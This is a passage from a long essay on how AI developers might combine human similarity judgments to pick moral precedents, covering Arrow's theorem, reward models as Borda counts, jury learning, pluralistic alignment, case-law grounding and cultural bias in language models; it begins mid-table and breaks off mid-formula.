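| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Three respectable methods retrieve three different precedents from the same rankings. The *Borda count* gives a precedent two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. *Instant runoff* drops Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. If the developer compares the precedents two at a time, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. *Ranked pairs* breaks this circle by ignoring the narrowest win, X's over Y, which puts Y first.

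The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can avoid every difficulty of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. Applied to precedents, his conditions would require the method to handle any combination of rankings and produce a consistent ranking for the group. If everyone ranks X as closer than Y, the group ranking must do the same. The group's order of X and Y must also depend only on how people order those two, not on which other precedents are in the store. With three or more precedents, the only method that meets all these conditions copies one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the last condition has to be given up.

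Philosophers have found the same problem inside a single person's idea of similarity, with features taking the place of voters. In the bag case, the mistake is the closer precedent when judged by intent, and the theft is closer when judged by harm. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) argues on these grounds that nobody can combine similarities in several respects into a useful overall similarity without letting one respect alone determine the result.

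Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, accept that Arrow's theorem rules out combining mere rankings. They agree that no single respect of similarity should determine the overall ranking, since a man with Caesar's nose may have little else in common with Caesar. They instead score each item numerically in each respect and add up the weighted scores. This method still satisfies unanimity, and the order of two items depends only on their own scores. Averaging people's ratings and averaging their weights avoid Arrow's theorem in the same way.

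However, the numbers must be comparable across respects. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* extends the theorem to scores whose unit and zero point are arbitrary for each respect. The paper also expresses doubt that real exchange rates between respects exist. If someone becomes less like you by gaining weight, how much closer to yours would his temperature have to get to make up for it? Most people would say the question has no answer.

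A developer can partly accept this. According to the paper, people may sometimes make up an exchange rate to suit themselves, as when car enthusiasts decide how many original parts an authentic reconstruction needs. Giving intent a weight of 0.8 could be such a decision. Putting everyone's ratings on a common scale is also a decision, because it fixes how much one person's "5" counts relative to another's. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't make a shared similarity measure impossible, but a developer who uses numerical ratings to avoid the theorem has to justify the scale.

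### Alike only where every group agrees

If the developer wants "alike" to sort cases into classes, then whenever one case is like a second and the second is like a third, the first must be like the third. Majority voting on each pair can break this rule. Suppose one rater puts the theft, the man's case and the mistake in one class, another groups only the theft with the man's case, and a third groups only the man's case with the mistake. Two of the three raters then judge the man's case to be like the theft, which is condemned, and two judge it to be like the mistake, which is excused, but only one judges the theft to be like the mistake.

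Fishburn and Rubinstein proved in 1986 that if a rule decides each pair separately, respects unanimous answers and always gives consistent classes, it must call two cases alike exactly when every member of some fixed set of people does. The set can be everyone, a few people or one person. In *Classification aggregation*, Filmus (2026) proved that a rule that gives consistent classes almost all the time must still behave nearly like a rule of this kind, unless there is some pair it almost never calls alike. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) places such results in a wider family that includes Arrow's theorem.

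These results are a reason to consider the unanimity rule for a system that needs clear classes. One version of the rule requires every *group* to agree, with each group's view fixed in advance. The results don't apply to graded distances, where a case can be fairly close to two precedents that are far from each other.

In the bag case, with a cutoff of 0.35, Group 1 accepts only the mistake as a precedent (distance 0.2) and Group 2 accepts only the theft (distance 0.3). The groups share no precedent, so the system must abstain or refer the case to people. This result doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, because each group has a veto. If the system instead averaged everyone's distances and kept the same cutoff, it would still abstain whenever Group 2 made up between 30% and 90% of the pool, because the average distance to each precedent would then be above 0.35.

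By abstaining when groups disagree, the system never imposes one group's view of similarity on another. It also identifies the cases where the choice of population matters, so people can give them more attention. But the chance that at least one group will reject a suitable precedent rises quickly with the number of groups. If each of ten groups rejected a suitable precedent 10% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would accept it only about 35% of the time. Real groups overlap in their views, so the figure should be higher, but a developer would still want to limit vetoes to groups with a strong claim.

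Abstaining isn't always neutral either. If the owner of the medicine is waiting for compensation, a system that gives no answer leaves the man better off. The people who receive the case still have to settle the disagreement, so the developer must choose them as carefully as it chooses the raters.

### What pooled comparisons lose

Most language models learn from human judgments by a method that combines those judgments without anyone explicitly choosing a rule. People say which of two responses they prefer, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a score that predicts those choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, this method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. A developer who pooled everyone's triads and fitted the same kind of model would presumably be using the Borda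 count to choose precedents.

The Borda count is sensitive to near-copies. With seven raters from Group 2 and five from Group 1, the theft beats the mistake by 7 to 5. A second case of someone taking an empty bag by mistake is then added to the store, and all twelve raters find it slightly less like the man's case than the first. Group 2 now ranks the cases theft, mistake, copy, and Group 1 ranks them mistake, copy, theft. The mistake gets 17 points and the theft 14, so the system excuses the man, although no rater has changed how they rank the theft against the original mistake.

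Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options in crowded regions. Finding those regions requires an embedding (a list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text) and a way to measure distance between embeddings, and the guarantee holds only for the embedding and distance measure the developer chooses. For precedents this looks circular, because the developer needs one similarity measure to protect another. The circularity may be harmless in practice, since people who disagree about intent and harm can still agree that two stories about empty bags are nearly the same.

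A model fitted to pooled comparisons can contradict a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen when the model must compute its scores from a fixed list of features, because fitting many other comparisons may mean getting that one wrong. Averaging individual weights can't cause this failure in the bag set-up, because if every person's weights put the man's case closer to one precedent than to another, the average weights do too.

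Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. A vote of 7 to 5 looks the same whether the five care a great deal or hardly at all. Researchers measure how much this could matter by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the average satisfaction people could have had and the average they get. Halpern and colleagues report that for standard reward learning, distortion grows at least in proportion to how reliably people choose the option they prefer, and at most in proportion to the square of this. Reliable answers can make distortion worse because a person who always picks the preferred option gives the same answer whether the preference is slight or strong. If the person sometimes wavered, their answers would show that the options were close.

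These are worst cases, and they concern satisfaction with responses, not accuracy about moral similarity. They still give developers a reason to ask each person for more than one comparison. With only one, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to do so.

### Jury learning

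Jury learning keeps each rater's judgments separate until the last step. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning* to detect toxic comments online. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of about 17,000, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, two people who had rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

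The method works as follows.

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment that nobody has rated. It resembles the systems that recommend films, and combines an embedding of the comment with learned numbers for the individual rater and for the groups the rater belongs to.
2. The developer fills in a jury of, say, twelve seats by stating who should sit in each. A seat can call for something simple, such as a woman, or for a combination, such as a Black woman who is politically conservative.
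3. The program draws real raters at random to fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and takes the jury's average. If the task calls for a category instead of a score, it takes a majority vote.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median of their results. A few badly modelled raters therefore do little damage, though an error that affects most raters would remain.

The program also shows how many of the juries disagreed with the outcome and can search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse it.

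The jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings for new comments were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version of the model that knew raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning nearly closed this gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62. Gordon and colleagues also compared predictions with the actual average ratings of 550 ten-person juries. Jury learning had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

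The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the results. The moderators gave non-White raters 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data, and non-binary raters 31.5 times. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The comments with reversed decisions were more divisive, as pairs of raters disagreed about 46.4% of them and 37.2% of the rest.

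The 13.6% figure is good evidence that the way a developer combines ratings changes real decisions. It is weaker evidence that the changes came from how the jury seats were allocated, because the comparison also switched prediction models, and even a jury with the original mix of raters would probably have reversed some decisions. The figure shows that the new decisions were closer to what the chosen jurors thought, but not that they were better.

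### Juries that compare cases

Jury learning predicts labels on single items. To use it for precedents, a developer would train the model on similarity ratings so that it predicts how alike a given person would find two cases. This needs far more data. Each rater in the toxicity data judged at least 20 comments, but 20 cases form 190 pairs, so 20 similarity ratings would cover only about a tenth of them. For each new case, the model would also have to predict how similar every juror would find it to every stored precedent.

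The last step, combining the jurors' predictions, would also matter more. Suppose a jury has seven members of Group 2 and five of Group 1. If the jurors predict verdicts, the program takes a majority vote and condemns the man, but if they predict distances, it averages the distances and excuses him. Drawing 100 juries makes no difference when the members of each group think alike. So outsiders who knew who sat on the jury couldn't work out the outcome without also knowing whether the jurors were predicting verdicts or distances.

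Taking a separate median for each pair of cases could also produce a similarity matrix that matches no jury's judgments. It may be safer to let each jury find its own nearest precedent and use the one that most juries choose. If 55 juries chose the theft and 45 chose the mistake, the developer would have a clear reason to refer the case to people.

Several later projects build on the idea. The model by Xu and colleagues that sends ratings to different components did about as well as jury learning on politeness and toxicity, and clearly better on the safety of chatbot conversations, where raters agreed least. It also trained about twice as fast. *Venire* (2024), a system for arranging panel reviews by online communities' moderators, notes that demographic information added little to jury learning's predictions in Gordon and colleagues' own tests. Contrary to the general pessimism about demographics,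 *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of characteristics explain a substantial part of the variation between raters, even though Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from using one characteristic at a time.

This dispute affects what a seat represents. If demographics predict little about people's judgments, a seat for "a woman over 60" mostly reflects the personal views of whichever woman the program draws. Repeated sampling and having enough women over 60 in the data then matter a great deal.

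Conitzer and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chatbots. A model would predict ratings from a description of the person giving them, and the developer would give it descriptions representing everyone the system affects. A voting rule would then pick the response. This arrangement could represent people who never rated anything, but it depends much more on the descriptions being informative.

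Other researchers use the word "jury" for a panel of language models. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), the system selects the models for each text based on their predicted reliability. Such a jury may be useful for checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. But it does not represent any group of people, and a developer who described it to the public simply as a jury could mislead them.

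### Who fills the seats

Gordon and colleagues think the person who builds a classifier is responsible for deciding openly whose voices it reflects. In their study, 13 of the 16 moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and 10 gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. These aims are sensible, but they don't specify how many seats each group should get, which can change the verdict. With averaging, the system excuses the man when Group 2 has seven seats. An eighth seat would lower the average weight on intent to 0.467, and the system would condemn him.

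Someone who can see the verdicts while choosing the seats can therefore pick a jury that gives the result they want, much as critics of casuistry feared that advocates would pick their precedents. Developers could guard against this by fixing the seats before running any cases. That is harder if the jury varies with the subject, as Gordon and colleagues suggest it should. In one of their examples, a news site gives four seats to women when an article is about women's rights. To choose a jury for the bag case, a developer would have to decide whether the case is mainly about people who lose medicine or people who make innocent mistakes. That decision depends on which features of the case are relevant, which is the question the jury was supposed to settle.

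Open seat allocation leaves the question of authority largely unanswered. The developer no longer hides its choice of whose judgments count in how it recruits people, but it still chooses the seats, the rule for combining votes and the characteristics that the original survey covered. For example, nobody can reserve a seat for victims of theft if the survey didn't record which respondents were victims.

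Specifying a jury is still worthwhile, because people can object to a list of jury seats much more easily than to a set of averaged labels. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their juries and let anyone try others. They compare this to the right of parties in American courts to challenge the removal of a juror. The comparison slightly overstates how open jury learning is to challenge, since in court both sides help choose the jury and a judge rules on their objections. The researchers also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and insist that the organisation remains accountable.

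A company could give up some of this control. Conitzer and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen to represent a whole population, elected representatives, and schemes in which people delegate their say to someone they trust. Any of these could set the seats and the combining rule, and revise them when people complain. The company, or a government, would still have to decide which population the assembly represents.

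## Keeping a separate measure for each community

Every way of combining judgments leaves some people subject to a similarity measure they reject. A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping a separate measure for each community. In the bag case, the system would store both groups' weights, excuse the man when it acts for Group 1, and condemn him when it acts for Group 2.

The main argument for keeping separate measures is that an average may match nobody's judgments, for example when half the raters compare cases by fairness and half by risk. Language models may already have this problem. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that their advice draws on so many sources that it is less forceful than any specific community would consider adequate.

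### Three forms of pluralism

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to serve or represent several value systems rather than an average of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of it.

- *Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
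- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting an outlook that someone specifies, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would give it.

Sorensen and colleagues were writing about answers to questions, but each form also suggests a way to use several similarity measures. The table applies each form to the bag case, with seven members of Group 2 and five of Group 1.

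| Form | What the system does | Result for the man with the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Applies every reasonable measure and reports all the results | "Some people would excuse him and others would condemn him" |
| Steerable | Applies the measure of a named community | Excuse for Group 1, condemn for Group 2 |
| Distributional | Picks a measure at random, in proportion to how many people hold it | Condemn, with a 58% chance |

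Overton pluralism suits a chatbot that gives advice, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do it. Overton pluralism doesn't help a moderator who has to either keep or delete a comment. It can also create false balance. If only one rater in fifty placed the man closest to the thief, listing both results side by side would mislead people. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

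Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a population would react, but it would make each verdict depend on chance. It can also conflict with Overton pluralism, since a reasonable view that 5% of people hold should appear in every Overton answer but in only one distributional answer in twenty. Steerable pluralism comes closest to keeping a measure for each community, but someone has to decide which outlooks the system may adopt, and using a broad label can stereotype the people it covers.

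Choosing a form doesn't settle whose judgments the system should match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how a check on the whole population can hide errors about each community. Suppose two communities are the same size, and 80% of people in one would excuse the man but only 20% in the other. A system that swaps these percentages still excuses him half the time overall, as the population would, but is badly wrong about both communities.

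Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that named both a form of pluralism and a real population. Only four of these tested Overton pluralism, and all four did so for a population as a whole. So there is little evidence on whether a model can show the range of reasonable views inside one country or subgroup.

### Case law grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether a group's own precedents guide decisions better than written rules do. In its three-step method, members of the group decide which precedents apply, whereas case repositories rely on experts to say which features matter.

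1. A program compares the embedding of the new case with those of the group's past cases and retrieves the 15 closest.
2. A member of the group, or a language model, marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The program adopts the most common decision among the accepted precedents. If there is a tie, it favours the decision whose precedent is closest to the new case.

Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people through Reddit and 60 through a crowd-work platform for two tasks. One was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Two groups did this task, people who had only seen toxic posts and people who had also been the target of one. Some participants used precedents, while others used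 the community's published guidelines or a list of signs of toxicity. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, did the tasks both ways.

The researchers counted a Reddit decision as accurate if it matched what the moderators had done, and a toxicity rating as accurate if it matched the group's average, rounded to a whole number. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with rules, in percentage points.

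| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, and people and the model improved in the same four groups, which is encouraging. But the human samples were small. The r/Coronavirus participants judged a single batch of ten comments. If three people judged each comment with each method, as Chen and Zhang planned, a gain of 23.3 points equals seven judgments out of thirty. The *p*-values for people in the four successful groups ranged from .010 to .045, which is fairly weak evidence when five groups are tested. The evidence for the model was stronger, with *p*-values from .004 to .011.

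A community's past decisions depend partly on who had the power to make them. For the Reddit communities, the results show agreement with moderators, who may not share the views of ordinary members.

### Why the precedents had to be binding

After marking the precedents, participants also made their own decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had accepted. In the four successful groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. Accuracy improved only when the program derived the decision from the accepted precedents.

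Participants therefore seem to have been better at recognising which past cases applied than at reaching the group's verdict themselves. If so, a developer might learn more from people's comparisons than from their verdicts. However, the binding method copies past decisions by the same moderators or group whose decisions count as correct, while a free decision also reflects the participant's own opinion. Some of the gain may therefore come from those past decisions and not from participants' skill in choosing among them.

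In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. Free decisions made after seeing the precedents were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on rules (*p* = .020), but binding precedents brought no significant improvement. Chen and Zhang suggest this may be because the community is permissive. Its moderators tend to leave ambiguous comments up, so there may be less confusion for precedents to clear up. This could explain why binding precedents helped so little, but not why free decisions improved so much. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that they don't have enough results to settle the matter.

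### Separate precedents without separate measures

Members of each group chose among the 15 candidates that a general-purpose embedding from OpenAI had already selected. A past case ranked sixteenth could not become a precedent, however relevant the group would have found it. If a participant rejected all 15, the program used the decision from the closest one, so the embedding alone determined the outcome.

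The length of the shortlist mattered somewhat. When Chen and Zhang simulated shorter lists, sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the correct decision, so even a perfect choice among them would have failed. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases for some groups but was still rising at ten for r/Games. A longer list reduces the embedding's influence but gives someone more cases to read.

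Newer systems also combine separate precedents with a shared measure. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) compared each Reddit comment only with precedents from the same community, but ranked those precedents with a general embedding. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a system built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu for posts that set men and women against each other. It finds the 16 nearest of about 40,000 past cases and counts a case's vote only if the new post meets that case's own similarity threshold. If the post meets none of the thresholds, a person decides.

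When the company changes its policy, it relabels past cases and leaves the embedding unchanged. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which had different correct labels under the new policy. The system remained, without retraining, more accurate than the alternatives they tried. A developer could presumably give each community its own labels in the same way.

That would handle disagreements about verdicts, but not the disagreement in the bag case. Both groups accept the same two precedents, so their stores would be identical. With a shared embedding and no further selection, the system would find the same nearest precedent for both groups and give them the same verdict. Case law grounding could still separate the groups, but only if both precedents were on the shortlist. Members of Group 1 could then reject the theft precedent as not applicable, and members of Group 2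 could reject the mistake precedent.

A developer who wants a separate measure for each community needs different weights for each one. *PrefPalette* (2025) comes fairly close by modeling each Reddit community's preferences as a combination of interpretable attributes, which outsiders can inspect much like a list of weights.

### Matching how a community divides

Communities also disagree internally, and a single verdict per community hides this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models reproduce such divisions. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each saying whether the person had behaved acceptably and why. In one dilemma, a parent of two asks whether it is all right to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers had a language model reword the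 dilemmas so that the models they tested couldn't simply recall the originals.

They then asked each model for as many judgments as people had given, and compared the percentages of human and model judgments that the behaviour was acceptable. The best individual models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of several models by 22. Models did well where people largely agreed, but in the most divided cases the panel was off by about 31 points, often because models kept giving the same verdict.

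The reasons differed as well. The researchers sorted them into 60 values, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in their reasons, while people's top ten made up 35.2%.

To narrow the gap, Russo and colleagues gave the models value profiles. They first estimated how often people invoke each value when discussing a given topic, such as family. For each judgment, they drew a few values at random according to these frequencies, weighted each one, and told the model to judge the dilemma with that profile in mind. One profile might stress loyalty and another fairness.

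This cut the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divided cases. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers hadn't used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. Profiles drawn from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, so the gains apparently depended on the detail in the 60 values, not just on adding random variation to a model that keeps repeating itself.

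A second version merged several profiles into one answer covering the range of reasonable views. When 100 people compared these merged answers with ordinary ones, they rated the merged answers clearly more pluralistic but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

The profiles varied by topic and not by community, and all the data came from one English-speaking forum. The study is good evidence that a model can imitate how opinion divides within one community. It doesn't show that the method would work for several communities, though a developer could build profiles for each community from the reasons its members give.

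A system can also match a community's verdicts without weighing features as the community does. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models with the decision processes of organisations. In one domain, models matched the organisations' decisions about equally well even though they followed those processes to very different degrees. Cases like the one with the bag would help distinguish such models.

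### How well models learn a community's outlook

Simply telling a model which community to speak for doesn't seem to work very well. For *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) showed profiles of Reddit communities to 17 models and asked which of about four comments each community would prefer, with questions covering 6,919 communities. The best model was right about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing, and accuracy was lower for small communities. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

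Describing a demographic group to a model has similar problems. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that models told to play a member of a group often rely on stereotypes and miss the variety within the group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found no evidence that such instructions reliably bring a reward model closer to the group's opinions.

Training a model on communities' own judgments works better than prompting it, though training a separate version for each community doesn't always add much. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities to test whether models could tell which comments a community had valued highly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best prompted model scored 0.62. The strongest trained model scored 0.73 with data pooled from all the communities and 0.74 with a separate version for each. Separate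 training helped a simpler model more, raising its score from 0.65 to 0.69.

*The Language of Approval* (2025) found that communities whose discussions differ most in meaning from the rest of Reddit do better with their own model, while more typical ones do better with a pooled model, which has more data to learn from. Both studies predicted approval, not similarity, but a developer could treat similarity measures the same way, starting with a shared one and adding a separate one only where it improves predictions. This would also save money, because ten communities would need 800 raters if each needs about 80 for a stable map, as in the Texas study.

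Training a model on a single outlook and hoping to switch it later is risky. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The more the models were trained, the worse they became at adopting the other side when told to. They rarely refused outright. Mostly, they could no longer recognise which answer expressed that side. Extra training on recognising the two sides restored much of the lost ability. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary training may do less damage. A developer who stores each community's weights outside the model avoids this problem.

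### The same case with different verdicts

With separate measures, two people who do the same thing can get different verdicts. If two men each take a stranger's medicine by mistake, the system may excuse one and condemn the other because they belong to different communities. The condemned man may see this as a failure to treat like cases alike.

Defenders can reply that legal systems accept such differences. An act can be legal in one American state and a crime in the next, and courts in one state don't have to follow precedents from another. Chen and Zhang mention jurisdiction as one of the things lawyers check when looking for precedents. Different rules in different places let people with different values live together without first agreeing on everything.

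Separate jurisdictions are tolerable partly because of the arrangements around them. People can usually find out which law applies before they act. Residents have some say in the law and can move away. A national constitution limits what each state may do, and rules determine which law applies when a dispute crosses a border.

Online communities have some of these features. People choose to join r/Games, can read its rules and can leave, and it is obvious which community a comment belongs to. Members often have little control over the moderators, which is the main weakness of the comparison. It still works fairly well here, especially as the worst outcome is usually a deleted comment.

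Separate measures work much less well for demographic groups. Nobody joins the group of people who have been targets of toxic posts, and nothing marks which posts that group's measure should apply to. Separate measures are still reasonable if the system only filters what each reader sees, because two readers can see different things without affecting each other. But if the system deletes posts for everyone, it has to choose one group's measure.

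Even where the comparison holds, separate measures need shared limits that protect basic rights, and someone has to set those limits for everybody.

### Who belongs where

Someone also has to assign people to communities, and a category that seems sensible to a researcher may have no members the researcher can find. Chen and Zhang asked Reddit users which communities they frequented and grouped the other participants by their answers to two yes-or-no questions about toxic posts. They had planned a third group for people who had neither seen toxic posts nor been targeted by them, but nobody they screened reported belonging to it.

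Developers could let people describe themselves. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes a system that asks for the user's perspective when it makes a prediction, for example by having them write a reason or choose from a list of values. This treats people as individuals, but it also lets them choose the measure that favors them. Once the man has taken the medicine, he has an incentive to say he cares mainly about intent. People would need to choose before a dispute arises, or the developer could use the measure of the community where the act took place.

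Assigning people by demographic data avoids this kind of manipulation but risks the ecological fallacy of inferring a person's views from their group's. Xu and Jurgens warn that it can also reinforce the boundaries between groups. A system that keeps giving people "their" group's answers may make the groups more distinct.

### Dissenters

A separate measure helps the people who agree with most of their community. Suppose 100 people divide evenly between the outlooks of Group 1 and Group 2. If a single measure follows one outlook, 50 people live with a measure they reject. Now suppose they form two communities of 50, one where 40 people share Group 1's outlook and one where 40 share Group 2's. With separate measures, only 20 people live with a measure they reject. But if each local majority is only 27 people, the number is 46, hardly better than 50.

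The benefit therefore depends on how well membership in a community predicts a person's outlook. The link looks weak for nationality, which explained little of the variation in ratings of offensive comments. It may be stronger for communities that people join because they like the norms.

Training methods can make things worse for dissenters. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used survey answers to adapt four models to 13 American demographic groups. Their training data treated each group's most common answer to a question as the right one, so a model could learn the same thing from a group split 55 to 45 as from a nearly unanimous one. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the best method raised the share of model answers that matched the target group's from 29% to 41%.

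All 13 groups gained on average, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for politics, gender and marital status. The groups in each comparison had the same amount of training data, so a developer who collects the same amount of data from every community may still serve some of them much better than others.

Developers can reduce the harm to dissenters by storing individual ratings instead of one average per community. They could then run a separate jury for each community, or refer a case to people when a community's members are closely divided. Dissenters would be visible, but a majority verdict would still overrule them.

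### Cases that cross communities

A system that keeps a separate measure for each community still needs a way to choose between them when the man who took the bag belongs to Group 1 and the owner of the medicine belongs to Group 2.

Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm happened. An AI system could likewise use the measure of the community whose market it was, provided both people knew the rule. This doesn't work for a chatbot conversation that isn't tied to any place. The system could also apply the unanimity rule to the two communities, but would then leave the bag case to people.

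A developer could ask each pair of communities to agree on a rule for disputes between them, but ten communities make 45 pairs, and some disputes involve more than two communities. The developer would probably need one rule for all the communities, and those that disagree about intent and harm may well disagree about that rule too.

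## Building the measure into a model and testing what it changes

Whether a developer chooses one similarity measure or several, it still has to get a language model to use them. The model has already learned a measure of similarity between texts in training, and if the developer does nothing, the model will apply that measure to the case of the man with the bag.

### The measure a model starts with

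A language model learns by predicting text, and in doing so it learns to give similar embeddings to texts that people use in similar ways. Companies then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Nobody has to specify which moral cases are alike, but the finished model still produces similarity judgments when prompted. Those judgments depend on who wrote the text and who rated the answers. A developer who keeps this default measure is therefore still choosing whose judgments to use, probably without knowing whose they are.

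In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. GPT's answers also tracked a country's averages less closely the more its culture differed from that of the United States, with a correlation of −.70 across the 49 countries that had data on cultural distance.

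Besides those questions about attitudes, the study included a test of similarity. In each triad, a person sees three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and says which two are most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in rich Western countries tend to pair by category, and people elsewhere more often pair by relationship. The researchers gave GPT 20 triads and repeated the test 1,100 times. Among 31 human populations, those whose pairings were most like GPT's were in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from people who took the test on one website, so they may not be typical of their countries.

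### An American model and a Chinese one

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found that an American model paired things by relationship more often than a Chinese one. We would expect the opposite if models simply absorbed the culture of the country that produced them. The researchers gave triads such as seagull, sky and dog to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, 100 times in each language. On a score that rises with pairing by relationship, GPT-4o averaged 8.10 and ERNIE 6.04, a large difference.

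The language of the prompt made almost no difference overall (7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English) because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. The researchers report ERNIE's score in each language, and GPT-4o's scores can be calculated from the averages.

| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

GPT-4o shifted towards relationships in Chinese, as the research on people would suggest, while ERNIE shifted away from them. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) had claimed that GPT and ERNIE both give more weight to context and relationships when used in Chinese. The GPT-4o results fit that claim, but the ERNIE results contradict it.

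Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the claim more generally. They criticize the earlier study for using only two models and between 4 and 12 items per task. In their four experiments, with eight models and 30 to 60 items per language, neither the prompt's language nor the model's country of origin had a consistent effect. Their experiments didn't include triads, and they had to write new items because the original ones weren't public, so this isn't an exact replication. But the results suggest that any effect of language is fragile.

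A developer therefore can't obtain Chinese similarity judgments just by choosing a Chinese model or writing prompts in Chinese. Hu and colleagues used only one model from each country, so they also can't show that the difference between the two models is related to nationality. A model's initial measure of similarity may not closely match that of any population.

Telling a model whom to imitate works somewhat better. *A Multi-Factor Evaluation of Fidelity in LLM-Based Cross-Cultural Surrogates* (2026) had models simulate 100 American and 100 Chinese participants judging similarity by category or by relationship. Five of eight set-ups reproduced the known difference between the two countries, and one came close to its actual size. Asking for a whole distribution of answers instead of one participant's helped, as did using models aligned with each culture. Pooling different models made the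 results more repeatable but shrank the difference between the countries.

This is encouraging, but psychologists have written about that difference for years, and the models may have learned it from their papers. A developer interested in a group that nobody has studied could not tell which of the eight set-ups to trust. None of this research used moral cases either, and knowing that a model pairs seagulls with the sky tells us little about how similar it would rate a theft and a mistake.

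### How similarity guides what a model learns

A model's starting measure matters because it affects how the model extends what people teach it. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied this with simple programs that learn scores for some actions and then predict scores for others. The programs never see descriptions of the actions. They have only a similarity matrix, which statisticians call a *kernel* when a program uses it this way. In the version the researchers analysed mathematically, the prediction is

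*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

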